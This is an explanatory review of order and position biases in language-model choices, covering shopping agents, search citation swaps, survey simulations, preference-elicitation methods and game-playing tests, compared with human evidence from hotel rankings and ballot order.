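Only four models had a statistically significant order effect on the original products. Thirteen did when the products had equal ratings, and the same thirteen did when prices were also equal. All thirteen except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product they viewed second.

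The last two columns cover the same products, first with a price difference and then without it. Removing the difference increased the order effect in 14 of the 17 models, most clearly in Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini, when only the ratings matched, being cheaper raised a product's chance of selection by 75 percentage points, and the order effect was about 10 points. When the prices matched too, the order effect rose to 47 points.

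Some models responded to cues other than position. Many of the trials added a message to one of the pages, such as a recommendation from a review site. With ratings and prices equal, o3 became 48 points more likely to choose a product with a favourable message, while its order effect stayed close to zero. GPT-5 behaved similarly. So a model that doesn't choose by position when products are otherwise equal may still depend heavily on something other than quality.

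The 4-point human order effect mentioned earlier comes from 1,500 choices that thirty people made between the original products. It was not statistically significant, but neither were the effects for 13 models on the same products, and four models had a smaller effect than people did. Large, widespread order effects appeared only in the matched trials, which had no human participants. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku depend on order far more than people do, but not how people would have chosen between products with the same rating and price.

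It is also unclear whether the agents were responding to viewing order or tab position, because they always started on the right-hand tab and then moved to the left.

Convenience may also have affected the agents' choices. After reading both pages, an agent is normally looking at the second product and can add it to the cart with one click, but it must switch back to buy the first. The agents had instructions to avoid unnecessary actions, which could have encouraged them to buy whatever was already on the screen. Cherep and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test could send the agent to a neutral page with two identical buttons after it had read about both products.

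### Eight products in a grid

Agents often choose from a page of results rather than between two open tabs. Allouah and colleagues studied this in a simulated shop called ACES, where an agent picks from a screenshot of the eight-product grid described earlier. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products at random and varying their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags.

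To estimate the effect of each feature separately, the researchers fitted a model that gives every product a score, with one term for its row, another for its column and others for its price, rating and so on. The chance of choosing a product is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. A product that scores 1 higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

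The published row and column terms imply the following chances of selection for eight identical products. Without position bias, each would be 12.5%.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
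| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favour the top row, but their preferences within the grid differ. GPT-4.1 chooses the product in the top left corner much more often than average, while Claude Sonnet 4 chooses it slightly less often than average. Gemini 2.5 Flash favours the third place in the bottom row over the first place in the top row. A baseline that records only whether the agent chose the first product would therefore miss most of the bias in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

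The table assumes that the row and column effects add together and are the same for every kind of product. It also extrapolates, since the eight products on a real page were never identical. If position affected a model's choice only when the model was uncertain, the effect could be larger than the table shows for closely matched products and smaller when one product was clearly better.

Strong position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, so trouble reading screenshots is unlikely to fully explain the bias. Telling the agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the bias.

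The position a model favours can also change between versions. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. Correcting the release's choices with a bias estimate from the preview would have made them more biased.

In a separate test, the researchers made one product slightly cheaper or higher-rated than otherwise identical alternatives, and GPT-4o sometimes failed to choose it. It missed the cheapest product in more than a quarter of trials when the price was only 1% lower, and the highest-rated product in 71.7% of trials when the advantage was 0.1 stars. Larger differences in price or rating led to far fewer mistakes.

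### First in the list and first to arrive

In all these experiments, the options were ready before the agent began to choose. But in a market where sellers reply to a buyer's request, offers arrive over time, and the first may come from a business near the bottom of the search results.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft Research, allows the order of search results and the order of proposals to be studied separately. Customers' agents search a list of businesses, then receive proposals from the businesses' agents. The first proposal had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, even where a business's place in the search list mattered little. With two equally good proposals, that advantage would give the first one 91% to 97% of the sales.

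The two effects may have different causes. An option's position in a list can affect how an agent compares it with the others. An early proposal can also win because the agent accepts it before seeing another, in which case the choice reflects how soon the agent stops looking rather than which business it prefers.

Different stopping rules may also help explain why the product viewed second usually won in the web shop, while the first proposal won in the market. The web-shop agents had instructions to visit every tab before choosing, but a customer's agent in the market can stop as soon as it has an acceptable offer. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same agents both sets of rules.

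Shuffling the search results would not remove an advantage based on speed, so a researcher could hold back all the proposals until the last one arrives, then show them together in random order. If the proposal that arrived first lost its advantage, early acceptance would likely have caused it. If whichever proposal was listed first won, the cause would be ordinary position bias.

An LLM baseline usually receives every proposal at once, whereas an agent may choose before all of them have arrived. Suppose an agent accepts an offer of $50 after a minute, and an offer of $40 for the same service arrives a minute later. A baseline given both offers would choose the one for $40. The two choices would differ even if the agent and the baseline gave price the same weight, because the agent chose before the cheaper offer arrived. A fair comparison would give the baseline only the proposals that the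 agent had received when it chose.

### Whether any place is best

No place was best for every model, and several models favoured different places in different experiments. GPT-4o-mini appears in three of the experiments above and in the test of LLM judges by *BayesJudge*:

| What GPT-4o-mini chose between | Favoured option |
|---|---|
| Two news summaries | Second |
| Two résumés from the highest tier | First |
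| Two résumés from the lower tiers | Second |
| Two identical products in one prompt | First |
| Two product pages with the same rating and price | Viewed second |

GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of two product cards, although its results on news summaries would suggest a preference for the second. Quality might explain part of the pattern, since the product cards described decent headphones and the model also favoured the first of two excellent résumés. Quality can't easily explain the difference between the product cards and the product pages, since both offered ordinary consumer goods.

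Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed even more sharply. It strongly favoured the second news summary but almost always chose the first of two identical products. The typed decision model Jev also reversed. It slightly favoured the second answer in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues but chose the first of two identical products in every trial of the experiment by Buecheler and colleagues. Both studies used Jev 1.13, so a model update is unlikely to be the reason.

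The prompts, labels and material all differed between these tests, and nobody has varied them one at a time to find out which one reverses the bias. Until someone does, researchers can't use the direction of a model's bias on one task to correct for its bias on another.

The experiments agree more closely about when order matters. In the web shop, the median order effect rose from 18.6 points to 27.0 when the researchers removed the price difference. GPT-4o picked the first product card more often when the sales message had little effect, and the model that read screenshots picked it less often as the prices moved apart. These results fit the log-odds model, in which the same position bias d changes more choices when the preference D is small.

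A few models don't follow this pattern because their choices depend so little on what the options are. GPT-4.1 Nano's order effect was about 90 points whether or not the products had the same rating and price. Choosing pairs with a clearer winner would probably do little to reduce the order effect in a model like that.

Most of these experiments deliberately used closely matched options. Yin and colleagues rejected pairs in which one option consistently won, and Buecheler and colleagues used products with matching specifications. The percentages therefore measure how the models handle near ties, and probably overstate the effect of order on a typical page where one product is plainly better. How much they overstate it depends on how often real agents face near ties, which laboratory experiments like these can't measure.

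## Order effects in usage logs and in human field data

Logs of agents' choices on real pages aren't enough to establish position bias, because shops and search engines usually sort by expected quality, and an agent may choose a high-ranked item because it is better. Logs may still be more representative than laboratory experiments, since they include both close and easy decisions.

Suppose an agent cites F percent of the pages that a search engine puts first and G percent of those it puts fifth. Let X be the percentage of the first-place pages that the agent would have cited if they had been fifth instead. Then

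F − G = (F − X) + (X − G).

The first bracket is the effect of place, and the second is the difference in quality. A log contains F and G but not X, because each page appeared in only one place. For one search agent, F was 85.1 and G was 42.8. If X was also 85.1, place had no effect, and if X was 42.8, place explains the whole gap. X could also have been above 85.1, which would mean that the agent preferred later results but still cited the first ones most often because they were better.

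Past choices can also influence the order. Expedia ranks hotels partly by earlier clicks and purchases, according to *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016), so a hotel that people often choose tends to move up. A search agent also influences the order because it writes its own queries, and a well-written query brings a suitable page to the top.

Logs are just as misleading about other features of a page. According to Search Engine Journal, the search-marketing company Ahrefs found that pages cited by AI systems were about three times as likely to contain structured-data markup, but adding it did not clearly increase citations. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of two million citations, found that similar associations disappeared once it controlled for site authority, because large brands received more citations and also built their pages differently.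 How closely a page matched the user's prompt still mattered, and search engines sort pages by roughly the same thing.

### Swapping pages in a saved search

Estimating the effect of position requires moving a page while keeping everything else the same. In the September preprint *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) did this with saved transcripts of a GPT-5.4 agent that answered 129 everyday questions. The agent searched with Exa, which returned five pages per search. It cited 85.1% of the pages it first saw in position one, and 66.0%, 54.0%, 49.8% and 42.8% of those it first saw in positions two through five.

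The researchers then looked for pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact, so that the agent could fairly have cited either. Another model, Grok 4.3, had to find an exact supporting quotation in each page without seeing the page's title, website or rank. The researchers kept one pair per question and chose it without knowing which pages the agent had cited. This left 113 pairs, and a human check confirmed 103 of them.

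Each replay swapped the two pages in the list but kept the original question, the agent's searches and all the other pages. GPT-5.4 then wrote a new final answer. The model saw no rank numbers or relevance scores, so it could infer rank only from the order of the list. In the main experiment, the researchers also rewrote one page of each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, and tested both versions in both positions.

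Putting the rewritten page above its rival raised the rewritten page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 14.9. The p-value was 0.035, but it rose to 0.35 after correction for the sixteen secondary tests, of which this was one. In a second set of 56 pairs, which kept the original text, the effect was 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.4 to +5.4.

One pair came from a question about whether an infrequent traveller should use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry to return to the United States. Both pages were from the US border agency's website, so the site's reputation could not favour either. GPT-5.4 cited the Global Entry page once when that page came first and never when it came fifth, while the other page received five to seven citations every time. Selvam and Ghosh chose this pair as an illustration, and most pairs showed no such change.

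Chance could explain the difference between the two sets of pairs (7.9 versus 0.0), which is only about 1.8 times its standard error. Text length may also have mattered, since the rewritten pages averaged about 580 words and the originals about 1,200.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the 42.3-point gap between first and fifth place, because most swaps moved a page by fewer than four places:

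| Places moved | Pairs in main experiment | Effect (points) | Pairs in second set | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −3.3 | 21 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 31 | +13.4 | 15 | −6.7 |
| 3 | 24 | +13.0 | 11 | +9.1 |
| 4 | 10 | +30.0 | 9 | 0.0 |

Swaps between first and fifth place are the closest match to the raw gap, but there were only 19 of them. In the main experiment, the interval for these swaps ran from 0 to 60 points. The study is good evidence that a typical swap matters much less than the raw gap suggests, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to place. Selvam and Ghosh also warn against treating the swap results as a share of the gap.

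Citing pages also differs from a forced choice because the agent could cite both pages in a pair. Its answers contained a median of 29 citation markers to six pages. Even when the agent cites both pages, their order may affect how it divides its citations between them. When the rewritten page had headings and lists, it received 48.4% of the pair's citations in the higher place and 37.9% in the lower. That difference remained significant after correction, but it covers only cases in which the agent cited at least one of the two pages in both orders.

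Random variation between runs made small effects harder to detect. When the researchers repeated 120 replays with identical input, the decision whether to cite the page changed in 15% of them. The main experiment had only one answer per condition.

The results also come from a single agent and a single search provider. With a provider that ranks pages less accurately, the first and fifth results would differ less in quality, and position might have more influence in a longer list. Other models may have a stronger bias than GPT-5.4. The replays keep the agent's searches fixed, so they can't show whether a good first result makes an agent stop searching earlier.

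### Opening a listing and choosing it

In a shop, an item near the bottom of the page can lose because the buyer never opens it, or because the buyer opens it and prefers another. The chance of a purchase is the product of two probabilities:

chance of being chosen = chance of being inspected × chance of being chosen once inspected.

Suppose 30% of visitors open the first hotel in a list and 10% open the tenth, and 10% of those who open either hotel book it. Then 3% of visitors book the first hotel and 1% book the tenth. A log of bookings would show three times as many for the first hotel, although position had no effect on whether people booked a hotel once they had opened its page.

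*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) studied the two stages separately in 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models, and compared the results with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings lower down, but the effect was smaller for the agents. Unlike people, the agents inspected the middle of the list least.

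This middle penalty resembles the theoretical result that text in the middle of a prompt often has the least influence on a transformer's output. But the theory covers text the model has already received, while a shopping agent is deciding which listings to open. The same mechanism could affect both, though the resemblance alone doesn't establish that.

At the choice stage, position effects occurred mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. More effort also reduced the middle penalty in every model that had one. If a researcher runs an agent at low effort and its baseline at high effort, the two may therefore disagree only because their effort settings differ.

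Most LLM baselines also skip the first stage, because the prompt contains every option in full. In a fair comparison, the baseline would receive only what the agent had read, as with late proposals in the simulated market. A second comparison, with the whole list, would show how much the agent lost by not reading further.

### Hotels and ballots in random order

The best evidence on people comes from experiments that randomised real lists. Ursu used an experiment in which Expedia showed some customers its usual ranking and others the hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months.

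When Expedia listed hotels in random order, people were more likely to click on those near the top, but once they had clicked, a hotel's position had no effect on whether they booked it. In Expedia's own ranking, position appeared to affect both clicks and bookings. Expedia assigned customers to the two kinds of list at random, so differences between the customers are unlikely to explain the different results. The apparent effect on bookings arose because Expedia's ranking placed better hotels higher, and a researcher using an ordinary log would mistake it for an effect of position.

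Ursu also tested why people click less often on hotels further down the page. Expedia sometimes inserted an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount, which pushed the hotels below it down. People clicked less on a hotel when an advertisement had pushed it down. Ursu concluded that the cause was the effort of searching, because the advertisement gave people no reason to expect the hotels below it to be worse.

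The average position effect was equivalent to $2.64 in the dissertation and $1.92 in the 2018 journal version, also called *The Power of Rankings*. Earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered lists, were as high as $35.

Elections are a second source of human data on order effects. Since 1975, California has drawn the letters of the alphabet at random to decide the order of candidates for statewide offices. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) examined 473 candidates in 80 races from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect on the vote shares of major-party candidates, but it helped minor-party candidates. In primaries it helped all candidates, and those from major parties typically gained one to three percentage points. Ho and Imai estimated that ballot order might have changed the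 winner in up to 12% of the primary races.

They attribute this to the effort of reading about each candidate. A voter who has found an acceptable candidate will stop if reading further seems unlikely to be worth the effort. Party labels make the decision easier in a general election, but all the candidates in a party's primary have the same label.

California draws a random candidate order only once per election, then moves the first name to the end of the list from one district to the next. A candidate may happen to be first in friendlier districts, and an analysis that ignores this can mistake existing support for an effect of ballot order. This could have affected an earlier study, which reported that being first instead of last gained George W. Bush 9.5 points in California in 2000. Ho and Imai therefore looked for patterns across many candidates. They attribute part of the earlier large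 effects to researchers testing so many candidates that some would show an effect by luck. Relying on a single draw would also be a problem if a researcher reused one random order for every trial with an LLM.

### An error or a human trait

A baseline should not contain an order effect when it is used as a reference for the best action, even if people have the same bias, because moving a hotel up a random list doesn't improve the hotel. But if a site lists better hotels first, position is evidence of quality, and a model that knows this and can't otherwise compare two hotels has a good reason to pick the first.

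Matching the size of people's order effect is not enough for a baseline that stands in for them. Ursu's figures imply an average purchase price of about $138, so an effect of $2.64 is about 1.9% of the price. Being listed first was also worth 1.9% in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices in the headphone and coffee-maker experiment described earlier. The two percentages match by coincidence, because they measure different things. The human figure reflects the effort of looking further down a list, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was shown both products at once and had nothing left to open. Position had no effect on Expedia's customers once they had opened the listings.

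The sizes of order effects in AI and human studies often can't be compared because the studies use different measures. For example, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) gave AI assistants five invented hotels with random attributes and measured effects in percentage points, whereas the published human results were elasticities and correlations.

The direction of the effect is more informative. The reading-effort explanation predicts an advantage only for early options. In the web-shop experiment by Cherep and colleagues, most of the agents with a clear order effect favoured the product they viewed second, while the human participants showed no clear effect in either direction. The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured opposite rows, so at most one of them can match the row preference of any given group of shoppers.

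If a model's order effect grows when the options are hard to distinguish, that is weaker evidence of a human trait. Human voters show this pattern, but so would any chooser with a fixed position bias in the log-odds model.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving people and a model the same options in random order under two conditions. In one, all the details would be visible at once. In the other, opening each option to see its details would take time or money. If people showed an order effect only in the second condition and the model showed one in both, the model's effect with all the details visible would be an error that people don't share.

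The researcher could then repeat the experiment after telling both groups that the order was random, which would remove any reason to treat first place as a sign of quality. If the effect disappeared in people but persisted in the model, that would again be evidence against using the model as a stand-in for people.

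## LLM choices as stand-ins for people, preferences and best moves

To avoid the cost of interviewing people, researchers sometimes survey language models instead. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed how much the order and labels of the answers can affect the results. They gave dozens of models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models favoured answers in particular positions or with particular labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers randomised the order, the models' answers moved close to an even split across the options.

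A model that answers at random can seem to represent people whose opinions are evenly split. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90 to 10. Random answers would split about 50 to 50, which is 5 points away from the first group and 40 points away from the second, so the model seems to represent the first group much better. The study found that models appeared to resemble whichever groups had the most even answers. Randomising the order of the options removed the position bias, but the models' answers then showed very little opinion.

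### Whether simulated respondents share human order effects

People also react to the order of survey answers, so a model that does the same could still be a good stand-in. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models showed response biases that survey researchers had measured in people, including order effects. The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern, especially those trained on human feedback. Even the models that shifted in the same direction as people also reacted to changes, such as typos, that had no significant effect on people.

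Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) later tested nine models on questions from the World Values Survey. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, they report that all nine favoured the last answer in the list. People tend to favour late answers when they hear a list read aloud, but early answers when they read it themselves. The models received the list in writing, yet their bias is more like that of people surveyed by telephone than that of people filling in a questionnaire.

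The evidence gives little reason to expect LLM position biases to match human ones in direction or size. The 2023 survey models favoured the letter A, the 2025 models favoured the last answer, and the shopping agents described earlier favoured different positions depending on the model and the task. The human effects in ballots and hotel lists were small, while some models choose almost entirely by position. An order effect in a simulated respondent is a sign of realism only if someone has measured the same effect in people answering the same questions in the same format.

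### How simulation studies control order

Most researchers who compare models with people would rather remove the order effect than reproduce it, and some already do so routinely. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one test, players drew cards from four decks over 80 rounds and had to learn which decks paid best. The researchers varied the order of the options by cyclic permutation, which repeatedly moves the first option to the end. Four decks then appear as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each deck occupies each place once.

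Cyclic permutation needs four lists, whereas covering every order would need 24. However, B comes directly after A in three of the four lists, and A never comes directly after B. If an option looks better next to a particular neighbour, the rotation won't cancel that out. In a learning task, a model that favours the first deck in the early rounds also learns more about that deck. Rotation prevents this from helping the same deck every time, but the early choices still affect the later ones.

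Rotating the order of the options also does not remove biases toward their names. In a second test, players guessed whether a coin was under a red box or a blue one, and the researchers estimated each player's bias toward red. The human estimates were close to neutral, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had a strong bias toward red and DeepSeek-R1 had a similarly strong bias toward blue. Because the order rotated, the colours are more likely than their positions to be the cause. The biases probably changed few guesses, because all five models almost always chose the more common colour.

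The main difference in that test was that people bet more as the odds improved, while most of the models bet about the same amount throughout. Order would not easily explain this. Li and colleagues checked whether their findings depended on the temperature, the scale of the scores, the story around the task or the role the model played. They do not list order among these checks, so the study does not show how much difference the rotation made.

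A different method suits questions with a known answer. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 questions about why a person acted as they did or what they would do next, with correct answers based on human consensus. It presents each question in six orders, moving the correct option through every position and shuffling the wrong options each time. The reported score is the average over the six orders. GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models, at 80.9%.

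This average is a fair estimate of accuracy when the order is random, but it doesn't show whether the answers change with the order. A model could score 80% by getting the same four in five questions right under every order, or by getting each question right in four-fifths of the orders. In the first case the model consistently differs from people on certain questions, while in the second its agreement with people depends on the order. The six runs are enough to tell these cases apart, so reporting how often each question's answer changed would require no more runs.

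Yong and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made most models less accurate, by 6.9% for those with up to 34 billion parameters and 3.1% for those with 70 billion or more. They suggest that the models reasoned toward the most logical answer, while people preferred the one that suited the situation. In the multiple-choice tests described earlier, some models depended less on order when they reasoned first. A researcher who turns on reasoning to reduce the order effect could therefore make the model imitate people less accurately.

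### When the correction comes from human data

Some researchers accept that a model's choices are biased and use a small amount of human data to correct them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, on a regional experiment in which an online shop had changed its delivery options. They had a model play thousands of invented customers and choose a delivery option for real past orders, which took 638,484 prompts. They then used human results from 10% of the regions to learn how much weight to give each simulated choice.

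For the other regions, the corrected choices implied that the change lowered the share of same-day deliveries by 0.65 percentage points, with a margin of 0.10. The full human experiment found a fall of 0.60 points, with a margin of 0.08. This is evidence that a biased stand-in can still be useful if researchers have some human data to correct it with.

The study does not mention randomising the order of the options. Its sample prompt lists two delivery options as A and B, and "Prefer not to buy it" as C. If that option always comes last, a model biased against the last position will choose to buy too often, and the simulation will underestimate the shop's lost sales.

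A correction based on human data can remove some of this bias, because a constant bias against option C can be corrected like any other difference between the model and people. But the method used for the regions only reweights choices that the simulated customers have made, so it couldn't restore an option that none of them chose.

Position bias does not cancel out in such an experiment, even when the customers with the old options and those with the new ones see the same layout. Suppose that a new feature raises the log-odds of choosing a delivery option by 0.5. If the model would otherwise choose that option half the time, its share rises from 50% to 62.2%, a gain of 12.2 points. If the option's position lowers its log-odds by 2 in both groups, the share rises from 11.9% to 18.2%, a gain of only 6.3 points. The position nearly halves the measured effect of the feature.

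Order could also inflate the agreement between individual customers and their stand-ins. In a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, customers chose among five stores, and a model that knew nothing about them made the same choice 42.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. If the customers and the model saw the stores in the same order, some of the agreement above 20% may come from a shared preference for certain positions in the list, as in the earlier agreement calculations. Giving the model each customer's past choices raised the match to 52.4%, which is better evidence that it can use information about a person.

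### From forced choices to a utility scale

Researchers who study a model's own preferences have no human data to correct its answers with. *Utility Engineering* tries to recover these preferences by asking the model which of two states of the world it would prefer. The paper's 500 outcomes range from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. These make 124,750 pairs, so a program chooses the ones likely to be most informative. The researchers present each chosen pair in both orders, and the model must answer "A" or "B". They add up the answers from the two orders and convert the totals into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

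They then fit a Thurstonian model, which represents the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a single number. If outcome x has mean utility μₓ and variance σₓ², the probability of choosing it over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. If x is ahead by one combined standard deviation, it is 84%. The program looks for the means and variances that best match all the recorded choices. If it finds a good match, the preferences are coherent in the sense that a single scale can account for them.

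Averaging answers over the two orders understates a preference, as shown earlier, and the size of the error varies across a utility scale. Suppose being listed first adds 1.5 combined standard deviations to an option's advantage and being listed second subtracts the same amount. The following table shows the utility gap a researcher would infer from the averaged answers.

| True gap in utility | Combined share for the better outcome | Inferred gap |
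|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56.8% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 65.1% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 84.6% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 96.7% | 1.83 |

The ranking and the point at which two outcomes are equal are both correct, but small gaps shrink by a much larger proportion than large ones. A gap of 0.5 loses about two-thirds of its size, and a gap of 3 loses about two-fifths. It is therefore safer to claim that the model prefers one outcome to another than to claim how strong the preference is.

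The fitted variances could also hide an order effect. A combined share near 50% may mean that two outcomes have similar utilities, or that at least one of them has a very wide bell curve. The program receives only the totals, which can't be used to distinguish real uncertainty about an outcome from a strong bias toward the letter A as the source of a wide curve.

### Indifference or artefact

If a constant answer of "A" indicates indifference, as the paper argues, then an even split after swapping the options is the correct score. The earlier example of GPT-4o choosing between a car and various sums of money supports this. The order of the options determined its answer at $3,000, near the price at which a person might also hesitate, but not at much lower or higher sums. If the layout alone determined the answers, there would be no reason for them to become consistent as the options grew further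 apart in value.

The transitivity results are also evidence that models have real preferences. A cycle occurs when a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that always answered "A" would have a combined probability of 50% for every pair, so a quarter of all triples would form cycles, assuming independent choices. But *Utility Engineering* found that the largest models formed cycles less than 1% of the time.

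A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence about close pairs. A model might follow presentation order whenever two outcomes are closer than some threshold on a scale, and otherwise always pick the better one. A triple can then form a cycle only if both gaps between neighbouring outcomes are below the threshold. If outcomes are spread evenly along the scale and order alone decides 16% of pairs, only 1% of triples form cycles. The finding therefore rules out a model that chooses mostly by position, but a large minority of choices could still depend on position alone.

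The first objection to the method concerns these close pairs. An answer that changes with the order may come from a fragile preference, as described earlier, or the model may have no settled view of the two outcomes. *Utility Engineering* notes that an agent may have gaps in its preferences, where it neither prefers one outcome nor regards the two as equal. Under forced choice, indifference, a fragile preference and a gap all produce the same even split.

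Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make a broader version of this objection. They tested whether surveys of models' cultural values produce stable results, and found large changes when they presented the questions differently. They also argue that a narrow set of experiments can support a misleading conclusion about a model's values. The strongest form of the objection is that order is only one of many arbitrary features of a prompt. Researchers can balance two orders, but they can't balance every wording, label and answer format. If changing any of these changes the results, the coherent scale may describe one questionnaire rather than the model.

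Slightly improving one option could help to separate indifference from other explanations. A model that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders, provided that it values the extra money. If it still answers "A" in both orders as the sum rises to $3,500 and $4,000, it can't be indifferent at every sum, because it would then have to be indifferent between $3,000 and $4,000 too.

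The range of sums over which the answer depends on order would also show the size of the position bias. Suppose that the model always chose the car below $2,000, always chose the money above $4,500, and answered "A", the option listed first, in between. If each doubling of the money adds the same amount of utility, the car is worth about $3,000, the geometric mean of $2,000 and $4,500, and being listed first is worth as much as multiplying the money by 1.5. Combining the answers from both orders would give an even split at every sum between $2,000 and $4,500, which would hide both the size of the bias and the model's preference for $4,500 over $2,000.

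A critic in an online debate about the paper similarly proposed treating "this outcome, listed as A" and "this outcome, listed as B" as separate outcomes with their own utilities. But the critic noted that a model may favour A on one question and B on another, so the letter has no single value. One way around this is to estimate the value of the favoured position in each comparison, whether it is A or B. The critic later accepted that always choosing the same letter is a sensible way to express neutrality when the question doesn't allow a tie, and then doubted that the exercise was needed.

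Both sides would agree that an answer that follows the order of the options is not evidence of a strong preference. They disagree about how to treat thousands of such answers. The evidence favours treating them as near ties when the model chooses consistently on either side, as GPT-4o did with the car. Without that check, it is better to treat an even split as missing information than as a measurement of equal value. Reporting the share of order-dependent pairs next to the utility scale would let others judge how much of the scale is based on them.

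### Best moves in games

When researchers use an LLM as a reference for the best action, usually nobody can check whether the action was right. Small games are an exception, because a computer can calculate near-perfect play. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five such games, including Kuhn poker, which has one hidden card per player, the larger Leduc poker, and Liar's Dice, in which players bid on hidden dice. A standard solver provided the reference strategy for each game.

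In one of their tests, the researchers reversed the list of legal actions in the prompt, so that "bet, pass" would become "pass, bet", and compared the model's choices under both orders. They used the same hands and a temperature of zero. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each action's probability. The distance is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the model always bets under one order and always passes under the other.

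Averaged over all five games, the distance was 0.21 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.27 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.19 for Mistral-Nemo. For scale, the study compares these distances with that of an agent that always takes the first action listed, which is 1 because reversing the list changes its action every time. Qwen is 79% of the way from that agent to one that ignores order, OLMo 73% and Mistral 81%.

The reference agent also shows why the choice of test matters. In another test, the researchers renamed the actions but kept their order. An agent that always takes the first action would pass perfectly, because the first action is still the same move under a new name. Someone who used only that test could mistake complete dependence on position for complete consistency. Reversing the order can also miss position bias. Reversal leaves the middle of three actions in place, so an agent that always takes the second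 action would appear to ignore order.

Any change of action counts toward the distance, so a distance near 1 does not prove that a model follows position. Kingston and colleagues also recorded whether the model's most common choice after the reversal was the same action, the action in the same place, or neither. The table leaves out the two games in which the test covered at most 12 decisions per model and did not cover most of the game.

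| Model | Game | Distinct decisions | Distance | Same action | Same place | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Kuhn poker | 10 | 0.10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen | Leduc poker | 147 | 0.20 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen | Liar's Dice | 49 | 0.23 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| OLMo | Kuhn poker | 12 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo | Leduc poker | 110 | 0.10 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| OLMo | Liar's Dice | 35 | 0.84 | 16% | 8% | 76% |
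| Mistral | Kuhn poker | 9 | 0.33 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Mistral | Leduc poker | 177 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | Liar's Dice | 38 | 0.93 | 8% | 3% | 90% |

In Liar's Dice, Mistral's distance of 0.93 is close to that of the agent that always takes the first action, but Mistral chose the same position in only 3% of decisions when the list was reversed. It usually picked a bid that was neither its original choice nor the one that had moved into that position. Liar's Dice can offer up to 12 actions at once, so a choice can change in many more ways than in a two-option test. A correction that assumed a fixed bias toward the first or last bid would not have helped here.

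The average over all games hides this problem because it gives every distinct decision the same weight. Leduc poker accounts for 177 of Mistral's 232 decisions, and reordering changed none of them. If the three games in the table counted equally, the distance would be 0.18 for Qwen, 0.31 for OLMo and 0.42 for Mistral. Mistral would then be the model most affected by order instead of the least affected.

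Mistral's perfect result in Leduc poker does not show that it played well either. Whenever it had the same legal actions, it chose the same one, whatever its cards and the betting so far. OLMo did the same in Kuhn poker, where its distance is also zero. Both models passed the order test by repeating the name of one action. Qwen always responded to the state of the game in Kuhn poker, but reordering changed one in ten of its decisions.

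The reversal test can expose an agent that follows position, but a low distance doesn't show that the agent plays well. A perfect player, one that always bets, and one that gives every action the same probability would all score zero. A researcher also needs to check that the model's action changes when the situation does.

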